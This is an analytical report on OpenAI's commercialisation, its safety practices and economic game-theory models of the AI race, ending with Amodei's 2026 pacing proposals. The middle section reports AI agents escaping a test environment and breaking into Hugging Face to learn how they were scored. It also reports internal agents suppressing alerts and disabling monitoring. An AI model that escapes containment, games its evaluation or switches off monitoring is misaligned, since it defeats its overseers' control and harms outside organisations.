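On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. It said it had not decided when to go public and that "it may be a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) links to a Reuters report from November that OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes the prospectus, outsiders have to rely on leaked figures and cannot see its contracts and warnings in the detail Anthropic had to provide.

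OpenAI's need for money has already changed ChatGPT, which began showing advertisements in February 2026. Altman had once called them "unsettling" and promised to use them only as a last resort. By August, OpenAI expected them to bring in $1 billion a year. Advertising also pays for social media feeds, which Altman has used as an example of a misaligned system.

### Whether the mission needed investors

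OpenAI defends its move away from being a nonprofit by arguing that only a business could raise enough money. It was already making this argument in 2019, when Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what the company would need. OpenAI's later spending supports the argument. In 2025, $1 billion would have covered about 11 days of its spending. Even if the Foundation sold its entire $130 billion stake for cash, the money would cover less than four years at the 2025 rate.

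The argument assumes that OpenAI has to build AGI itself. But OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI safely, and helping others would have been far cheaper. It also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it evidently wanted to lead even before it had investors.

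OpenAI was able to attract investors while their returns were capped. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into the company between 2019 and 2025 under the old structure, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI's plans required more money, and SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that a $22.5 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring. OpenAI may well be right that it could not have stayed at the front with the caps in place. If so, staying there required it to give up a safeguard that it had adopted to discourage dangerous launches.

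Musk sued in 2024 to undo the change, claiming that Altman and Brockman had misused $38 million he had donated to a charity. He asked the court to remove both men, break up the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyer argued that the money had come without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk also runs a rival AI business, which would have gained from OpenAI's defeat.

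On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises as a charity. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps, while OpenAI argued that he had known enough to sue years earlier (Daily Journal). Musk said he would appeal.

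### Whether commercial pressure changed safety practice

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's team studying how to control superintelligence. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped). According to another former researcher, nearly half of the people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by that August. Leike was in a good position to judge, but in that remark he did not identify any test that OpenAI skipped or any model that it released too early. Also in May 2024, OpenAI announced a safety committee on its board, which it later said can delay a major release until the committee is satisfied (OpenAI 2025).

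In the spring of 2025, press reports made the more specific allegation that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023 (The Decoder). The company does not dispute that it releases models more often. When it rewrote its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, OpenAI said that it had built automated tests to keep up with a "faster cadence" and that experts still carried out deeper checks. This only partly answers the allegation, because automated tests can run overnight, but people looking for dangers that nobody has thought of need time to try things, and a shorter review gives them less.

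The new framework also included a clause that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

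A clause like this could let a single careless company start a race to the bottom. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause alone, that holding back a dangerous system adds little safety if a similar one is already on sale. But a second system can still add risk, because each has its own users and its own chances to fail. The promise of a public announcement is probably the most useful condition, since outsiders could at least see that the standard had been lowered.

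An outside reviewer, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new framework clearer than the old one and welcomed its attention to the risk that misaligned models might do damage inside the company before release. But the reviewer thought it was a weak commitment because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about competitors and of OpenAI's decision to give less weight to the danger of AI manipulating people.

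The record shows that OpenAI tests its models faster than it used to and has made one of its safety standards depend partly on what its rivals do. Both changes are what commercial pressure would produce, but nobody outside the company has shown that either one led it to release a model that longer testing would have stopped.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's agents caused damage before release in July 2026, when they escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. No customer had asked for this, and the models were not on sale.

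OpenAI responded in August by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards and began another rewrite of its framework (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). The pause shows that OpenAI does not always put speed first. But it followed an embarrassing public failure, which made it easier to justify to investors than a pause over a danger that nobody else had seen.

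California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He called the attack foreseeable and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, sets out his main allegations:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- It ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.
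- It told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.
- It misled the public about how strong its safeguards were.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

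OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

The first part of this reply is accurate. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models during tests between July and September 2026, and Meta and Google confirmed others. But this is only a partial excuse. Four competing companies failed to contain their agents within a few months of each other, which may mean that containment is very hard, or that all four were too rushed to do it properly.

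Neither the incident nor the lawsuit shows that speed was the cause. The isolation failed and the agents pursued a good score in a way nobody intended, but both could also happen at a company that wasn't rushing. Bonta's claim about the ignored warnings comes closer to showing that speed was the cause, because carrying on after seeing agents escape would be a choice. He still has to prove the claim and rule out the possibility that the staff misread the signs.

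The fines he seeks would hardly affect that choice. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, which it takes in about every three minutes. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled, and an order to change how the company runs its tests could cost far more than any fine. A trial might also reveal internal messages about why OpenAI kept testing after the first signs of trouble, which would be much better evidence about the role of speed than anything now public.

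## Economic models of why companies race despite the danger

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much haste contributed to its accidents. Economists have instead worked out whether a company that fully understood the danger would hurry anyway.

Suppose two companies can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10, and each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one company races and 12% if both do. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows a company's average payoff.

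| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Race | −1 | −7.6 |

A company that races alone has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100, so on average it loses 1. It would do better to hold back. But if its rival is already racing, it faces a 10% chance of losing 100 even if it holds back. Joining the race raises that risk to 12% but gives it a 44% chance of gaining 10, so its average loss falls from 10 to 7.6.

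Economists call an outcome an equilibrium if no company can do better by changing only its own choice. This example has two equilibria. If both companies hold back, neither wants to start racing. If both race, neither wants to stop alone, although both would be better off stopping together.

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so any agreement to stop fails. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is wrong once the danger is large enough. If W is the value of winning and D is the cost of catastrophe, racing alone is a bad bet whenever the chance of catastrophe is above W ÷ (W + D). In the example, W is 10 and D is 100, so the threshold is about 9.1%. Above it, the game is a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they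 trust each other not to go off after rabbits. Assurance that the other company is holding back is then more important than punishments.

Near the threshold, small differences of opinion about the risk can change whether a company races. At a 9% risk, a company racing alone would gain 0.1 on average, so each would want to race even if the other held back. A company that puts the risk at 15% therefore cannot count on a rival that puts it at 5% to hold back, however well each can see what the other is doing. The threshold rises with the value of winning, so it is higher for an executive who hopes to live for centuries. If winning were as good as catastrophe would be bad, the threshold would be 50%.

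### Cutting safety to finish first

Companies also choose how careful to be while they race. In an early model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

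The model also includes "enmity", a number that measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, to 1, where a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred, since a company that would go bankrupt if a rival won has a financial reason to mind losing.

The next table applies the model's formulas to teams whose capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2, so luck and skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

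| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, public information about capability can also raise the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams with no information about capability can't tell when a race is close, so they don't cut safety as far in close races as informed teams do.

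At the highest level of enmity in this model, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Few executives would say that losing to a competitor is as bad as human extinction, so companies are probably less reckless than the teams in the model.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one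 that wins". This is the choice between −10 and −7.6 in the opening example.

The critical number also determines how extra chips or money affect safety. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work without falling behind, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with only two or three competitors could therefore increase the danger.

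The model may also explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that binds every company would reduce the pressure on each to cut back on safety. An executive who asks for such a rule may be sincere about the danger or may want to make more money in a less competitive market, and in this model both motives lead to the same request.

### What a month of delay is worth

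Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a much more detailed model, which estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs compete, and each chooses how to divide its chips. Racing labs put 50% into research on stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and they get through the period in 18 months.

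Progress speeds up because AI helps with the research and the labs' computing power doubles every six months. The first half of the improvement takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Three-quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

Hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

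The term h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use. The second term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with speed and disappears during a pause. Both h and k rise as AI becomes more capable. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage by roughly 64%.

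If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For the racing labs, H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

Waiting a month lets the labs reach each later stage knowing more about safety, which lowers H by about 0.11 at the racing pace. It also exposes them for longer to the models they already have, which raises H by about 0.03. The net reduction is 0.083, or 8.3%, which Gan calls the "value of a month". The chance of catastrophe falls by less, from 75% to about 73%.

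A month's delay raises each lab's expected payoff by 8.3% only if all three labs wait. If one lab waits alone, H falls by a third as much, which raises that lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. But waiting also lowers its payoff by 2.75%, of which 0.25% is because money that comes later is worth less and 2.5% is because its rivals become more likely to win the market. The gain and the loss cancel, so the lab continues at full speed. If all three waited together, their odds of winning would not change, and each would give up 0.25% to gain 8.3%.

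Gan multiplies the single lab's figures by three to compare them with the industry's. Discounting (the lower value of money received later) then accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the externality accounts for 0.5, because each lab ignores how its delay protects the other two. Competition for the market accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

These figures are less solid than they look because Gan did not measure how much a head start is worth. He assumed that half of the industry's value goes to one winner and the rest is split equally among the labs, then chose the reward for arriving early that would make labs put 50% of their computing into research. With that reward, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. The 7.5 points are therefore what discounting and the externality leave unexplained. If lab leaders hurry because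 they think the danger is small or believe in superintelligence as a cause, this method would still attribute their speed to commercial competition.

The table compares the race with what the labs would do under other conditions. A "common rule" sets the same research share for every lab, at the level best for all the labs together.

| | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
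|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Research under the common rule nearly stops. It still gets through the takeoff in 69 months because the model assumes that the labs' computing power keeps doubling every six months. By the end, they have almost 3,000 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than 50% of what they started with. Companies pay for new chips largely with money from customers and investors who expect better models, so it is hard to believe that they would keep buying at this rate when research had nearly stopped. The row with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what a rule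 might achieve, and even there the risk remains close to 50%.

The common rule is also based only on the labs' interests. It gives no weight to patients who would wait longer for cures or to everyone else who would die in a catastrophe.

Removing the commercial reward for being early lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the harm its own research does, the risk falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

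### One careful lab, or none with a secret

Suppose one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule by itself. Its rivals cut the share of their computing used for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about 27% of the reduction that would result if every lab had to keep to the same pace.

Acting alone would still bring the world a large gain, but it would leave the lab worse off. By Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. Each rival's payoff would roughly double, because the rival would be safer and face one fewer competitor. Under the common rule, all three labs' payoffs would more than triple. A company in this position therefore has good reason to call for a rule, but little reason to act before its rivals do.

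Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company slowing down first. In their model, if a company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. If the prize were smaller than he assumes, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. At the values he uses, they hardly react unless the slowdown is drastic.

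Requiring more safety work would still leave the risk high if labs kept racing. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing into safety, racing labs would move all the rest into capability research and stop serving customers. The risk would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for labs with the same safety budget under a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House's September 2026 accord, which provides for audits but no speed limit, will not slow the race.

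Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab and add to a danger they all share, so each lab would have to consider all the harm it did. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

Companies spend too little on research if competitors can copy the results for free. Economists usually see this as a problem, and countries have patents to address it, but here the aim is to reduce research spending. A lab would regain part of its advantage if it published its findings three months late or kept some research private. Gan also notes that foreign rivals would read everything. So would anyone who wanted to use the methods to do harm, a danger that his model leaves out.

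### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

Nuclear weapons have deterred war partly because war would be so terrible. Tan argues that the same reasoning fails for AGI, using a model of two competitors who must decide when to launch. Let p be the chance that the system is safe, V its value, D the cost of catastrophe to each side and I the cost of launching. In a race where the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

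Launching first: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Coming second: −(1 − p) × D

Both lines contain the same loss from catastrophe, which cancels when a competitor compares them. The advantage of going first is therefore p × V − I, however large D is.

If p is 90%, I is 1 and D is 100, each side prefers to launch first whenever V exceeds 1.1, but launching has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds 12.2. Between these values is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where competitors launch even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling D, the cost of catastrophe, raises the top of the region to 23.3 and leaves the bottom at 1.1, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

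Companies have more reason to race when each believes it is the safest, though at most one of them can be right. If a company thinks its system would be 92% safe and its rival's only 90%, going first gains it an extra 2% of D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The more a company fears catastrophe, the larger the premium, so the most worried companies have the strongest reason to hurry. Amodei's argument that careful companies should not leave the technology to others has this form, as does Elon Musk's explanation for founding the AI company xAI.

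The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that somebody is certain to launch. A company that compares only first place with second place rules out the possibility that nobody launches, which is worth 0 in the opening example and is better than either. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that rivals will now accelerate by default.

He also assumes that a second competitor adds nothing to the danger. In the opening example, however, joining the race adds 2 percentage points of risk, so the cost of a catastrophe does not cancel out when a company compares joining with staying out. If a catastrophe cost each company 1,000 instead of 100, joining a rival's race would yield −115.6 and staying out −100, so the company would stay out. A worse catastrophe therefore deters racing if each extra racer makes a catastrophe more likely. That seems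 probable, since every lab is training its own models and several have already let agents escape.

### When self-interest favours holding back

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that pausing can be in a competitor's own interest. It models two states, each of which can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but remove the danger.

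The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states. Each is the harm from a catastrophe, expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| What the loser keeps | Racer's chance of beating a state that pauses | Pausing together is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% of the winner's payoff | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
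| Nothing | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good, at least for people who would not risk it for a chance at a very long life. On these numbers, both states should stop racing. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think the room for a moratorium is limited today, because leaders act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. The researchers cite opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes as signs that concern is growing.

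A large lead changes the result. If one state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. The leader's advantage lets it be careful, while the weaker state has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk.

The paper's "pause" is more attractive than a real one would be, because a state that pauses still builds superintelligence in the end and can still win, and its precautions always work. Dropping either assumption would raise the thresholds. The model also has each state choose only once, so neither can react if the other cheats.

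*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other by changing speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily in the background. AI poses no danger until it becomes more capable than safety research can handle. Beyond that point, it could cause a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and in most versions of the model the risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research.

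If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies is for both companies to race. If it is high, the only one is "pacing", in which a company that is ahead waits for safety research to catch up, and companies that are level advance together only as fast as safety research does. At intermediate levels of risk, either equilibrium is possible, as in the opening example. Suppose that joint progress at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and that safety research moves half as fast. Racing would then add about 10 percentage points to yearly profit growth, and if the risk were constant, both companies would be better off pacing once it exceeded about 10% a year.

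This is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion, even though the companies in this model care only about profits. A company here can pause knowing that a rival who catches up will face the same danger and have the same reason to stop. In Tan's model, the game ends with the first launch, so there is no later point at which restraint could benefit a company.

Which model is closer to the truth probably depends on the stage of the race. AI companies now release new systems every few months and can respond to one another, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a company believed that its next system would decide the race permanently, it would be in the situation Tan models. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies always know exactly how much capability is safe, which real companies do not.

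The models' conclusions about secrecy differ for a similar reason. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once, so they use information about rivals only to judge how little care they can get away with. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while everyone can see that the finish is far off, but to trigger a sprint when a trailing company learns that its rival is about to launch. Monitoring therefore looks more useful early in a race than late.

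### How much depends on the assumed risk

Gan's 75% is a judgement the AI Futures Project made for a worked example. His lower figure, 25%, is a group of forecasters' 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over before 2100. He also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a compromise between surveys that ask about different disasters.

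| | 75% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month at the racing pace | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Average share over both orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the commercial contest explains less than half of the gap on average. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the externality explain the whole gap in Gan's calculation. If racing carries a 10% risk, for example, a month's delay is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that those two factors account for. Labs would then race at least as fast as he assumes even if being early won them no extra customers.

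This complicates the commercial explanation for unsafe speed. Prizes are needed to explain why people who believe in a 75% chance of disaster would keep going, but an executive who puts the risk at 5% needs only ordinary impatience and a habit of ignoring other people's losses. Amodei's own estimate of the risk, 10 to 25%, includes the point where Gan's answer changes.

### Whether the winner takes most of the prize

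Nearly all of these models assume that coming first is worth much more than coming second, and their results are sensitive to that assumption. In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their computing into research, and the risk is 75%. Making a head start half as decisive lowers those figures to 8% and 49%, while making it twice as decisive raises them to 95% and 81%.

In the opening example, suppose a company that holds back can safely follow its rival a little later and still win a share of the market. If that share is worth more than about 27% of the prize, the company does better by holding back than by joining the race, so the race is no longer an equilibrium.

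Recent history suggests that followers can do far better than this. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a famous head start, but Anthropic now has higher revenue. In November 2026 the two companies released proofs of the same famous theorem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes the view that espionage could also make any country's lead short-lived.

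The usual reply is Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors and the leader's advantage grows. ChatGPT did not design its successor, but later systems might. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes this more plausible, but it does not show that the leader is pulling away, since rivals also use AI for research.

When rivals are only months behind, the prize for finishing first is smaller, but the leader has less time for precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. A tight race is safer only if the companies also believe that finishing second would be very profitable. Their beliefs matter more than whether they are right, and a company that tells investors about a $30 trillion market gives them reason to expect a very large first prize.

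Governments or companies could arrange for the loser of the race to receive part of the prize. Tan calculates that, with the numbers used for his model above, the loser must receive about 48% of it before competitors wait as long as society would want. He suggests a version of the windfall clause that would pay part of the winner's profits to its rival. If the winner gave the money to charity instead, its competitors would still receive nothing.

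*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would help labs share computing power and data for a fee. A lab that cheated would lose access to future deals. Sharing would also speed up progress, so the fee would have to cover the extra risk of catastrophe. Setting the fee would require pricing that risk, but the probabilities needed to do so are missing. The broker would also have to start work before progress became too fast.

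### Liability and reputation

The models mostly treat safety as a cost with no reward except survival. The result could be very different if careless companies suffered a loss that careful ones escaped, because that loss would not cancel out in Tan's equation. In the opening example, joining the race is better than staying out by only 2.4. An expected penalty slightly above that, about a quarter of the prize, would keep a company out even while its rival raced.

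Tan proposes that companies deposit money before they launch and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. A fine for causing a catastrophe would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it. To make competitors as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer from global ruin. He accepts that nobody could pay this much, but any smaller deposit would still discourage an early launch, and companies might be able to afford the full amount for disasters that people survive.

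Existing penalties, such as the fines that California seeks from OpenAI, are far smaller than that. Damage to reputation may be a stronger deterrent, since a business that loses customers' data or breaks into another company's systems can lose contracts within weeks. Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race by itself, because the prize stays as large as before. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence against his prediction.

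Customers can also reward safety directly. They prefer an AI that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so some alignment work pays for itself. An economic model that divides every budget between speed and safety leaves out this effect, and Amodei's hope of a "race to the top" depends on it. Customers notice failures that happen to them, but they cannot tell whether a lab has reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%. They also have no reason to pay one supplier more for a benefit that every other supplier's customers would get too.

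## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for "pacing", which means slowing but not stopping the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He asked for a rule that would also bind his company's rivals, as a worried company in Gan's model would want.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. For much the same reason, Bostrom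 recommends hurrying to AGI and pausing just before superintelligence.

Amodei was persuaded partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and so could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The Hugging Face break-in also persuaded him. It did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

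Amodei presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, but Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Amodei's main rival, OpenAI, had reached a similar conclusion a few days earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### Three steps and five principles

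Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
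3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and had begun working with some by November. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that such teams would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would not slow Anthropic down. Their main use for pacing would come later, if companies ever agreed to limit how fast they develop AI and someone had to confirm that each one complied.

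In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would show outsiders what a company was doing, but only the speed limit and the pacing rule would directly control how fast it developed AI. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

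### How to measure speed

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. The simplest is to count the operations a company uses to train a model, because large data centres are hard to hide. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave reasons to doubt this measure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had driven recent growth in capabilities more than extra compute had. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used.

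Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that kept its training compute constant would still progress as if its compute grew sixfold every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a fixed limit on training compute would soon allow models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

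Regulators could measure capabilities directly instead, but a company close to the limit would then have a reason to prefer tests on which its models did badly. Evaluators inside the company might notice this. Limits on compute would also be of some use, because researchers with fewer chips could test fewer ideas for better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

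### What the other companies did

Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest labs within nine hours. The fourth was presumably Google DeepMind, which Hassabis heads. But Huamani reports that some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

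OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within days. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI had said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and supported state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem".

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had already questioned whether OpenAI meant it. He pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Because no national rule existed, defeating a state's audit law would have left that state with no audit requirement, even if the company honestly preferred one national rule to many state ones. Bores was describing what OpenAI did before Altman endorsed pacing, so how the company treats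 the next such bill will be a better test of the endorsement.

The endorsements had no obvious effect on the speed of AI development in the following weeks. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic was for October, the month after Amodei's essay.

### How a "race to the top" is meant to work

Amodei also hopes that competition can improve safety without a law. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes the others to copy it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

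His evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, he writes, and many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

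This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But in this account Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice to help them get a job at Anthropic. OpenAI's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators is a better example, although OpenAI was already calling for stricter rules and might have made it anyway.

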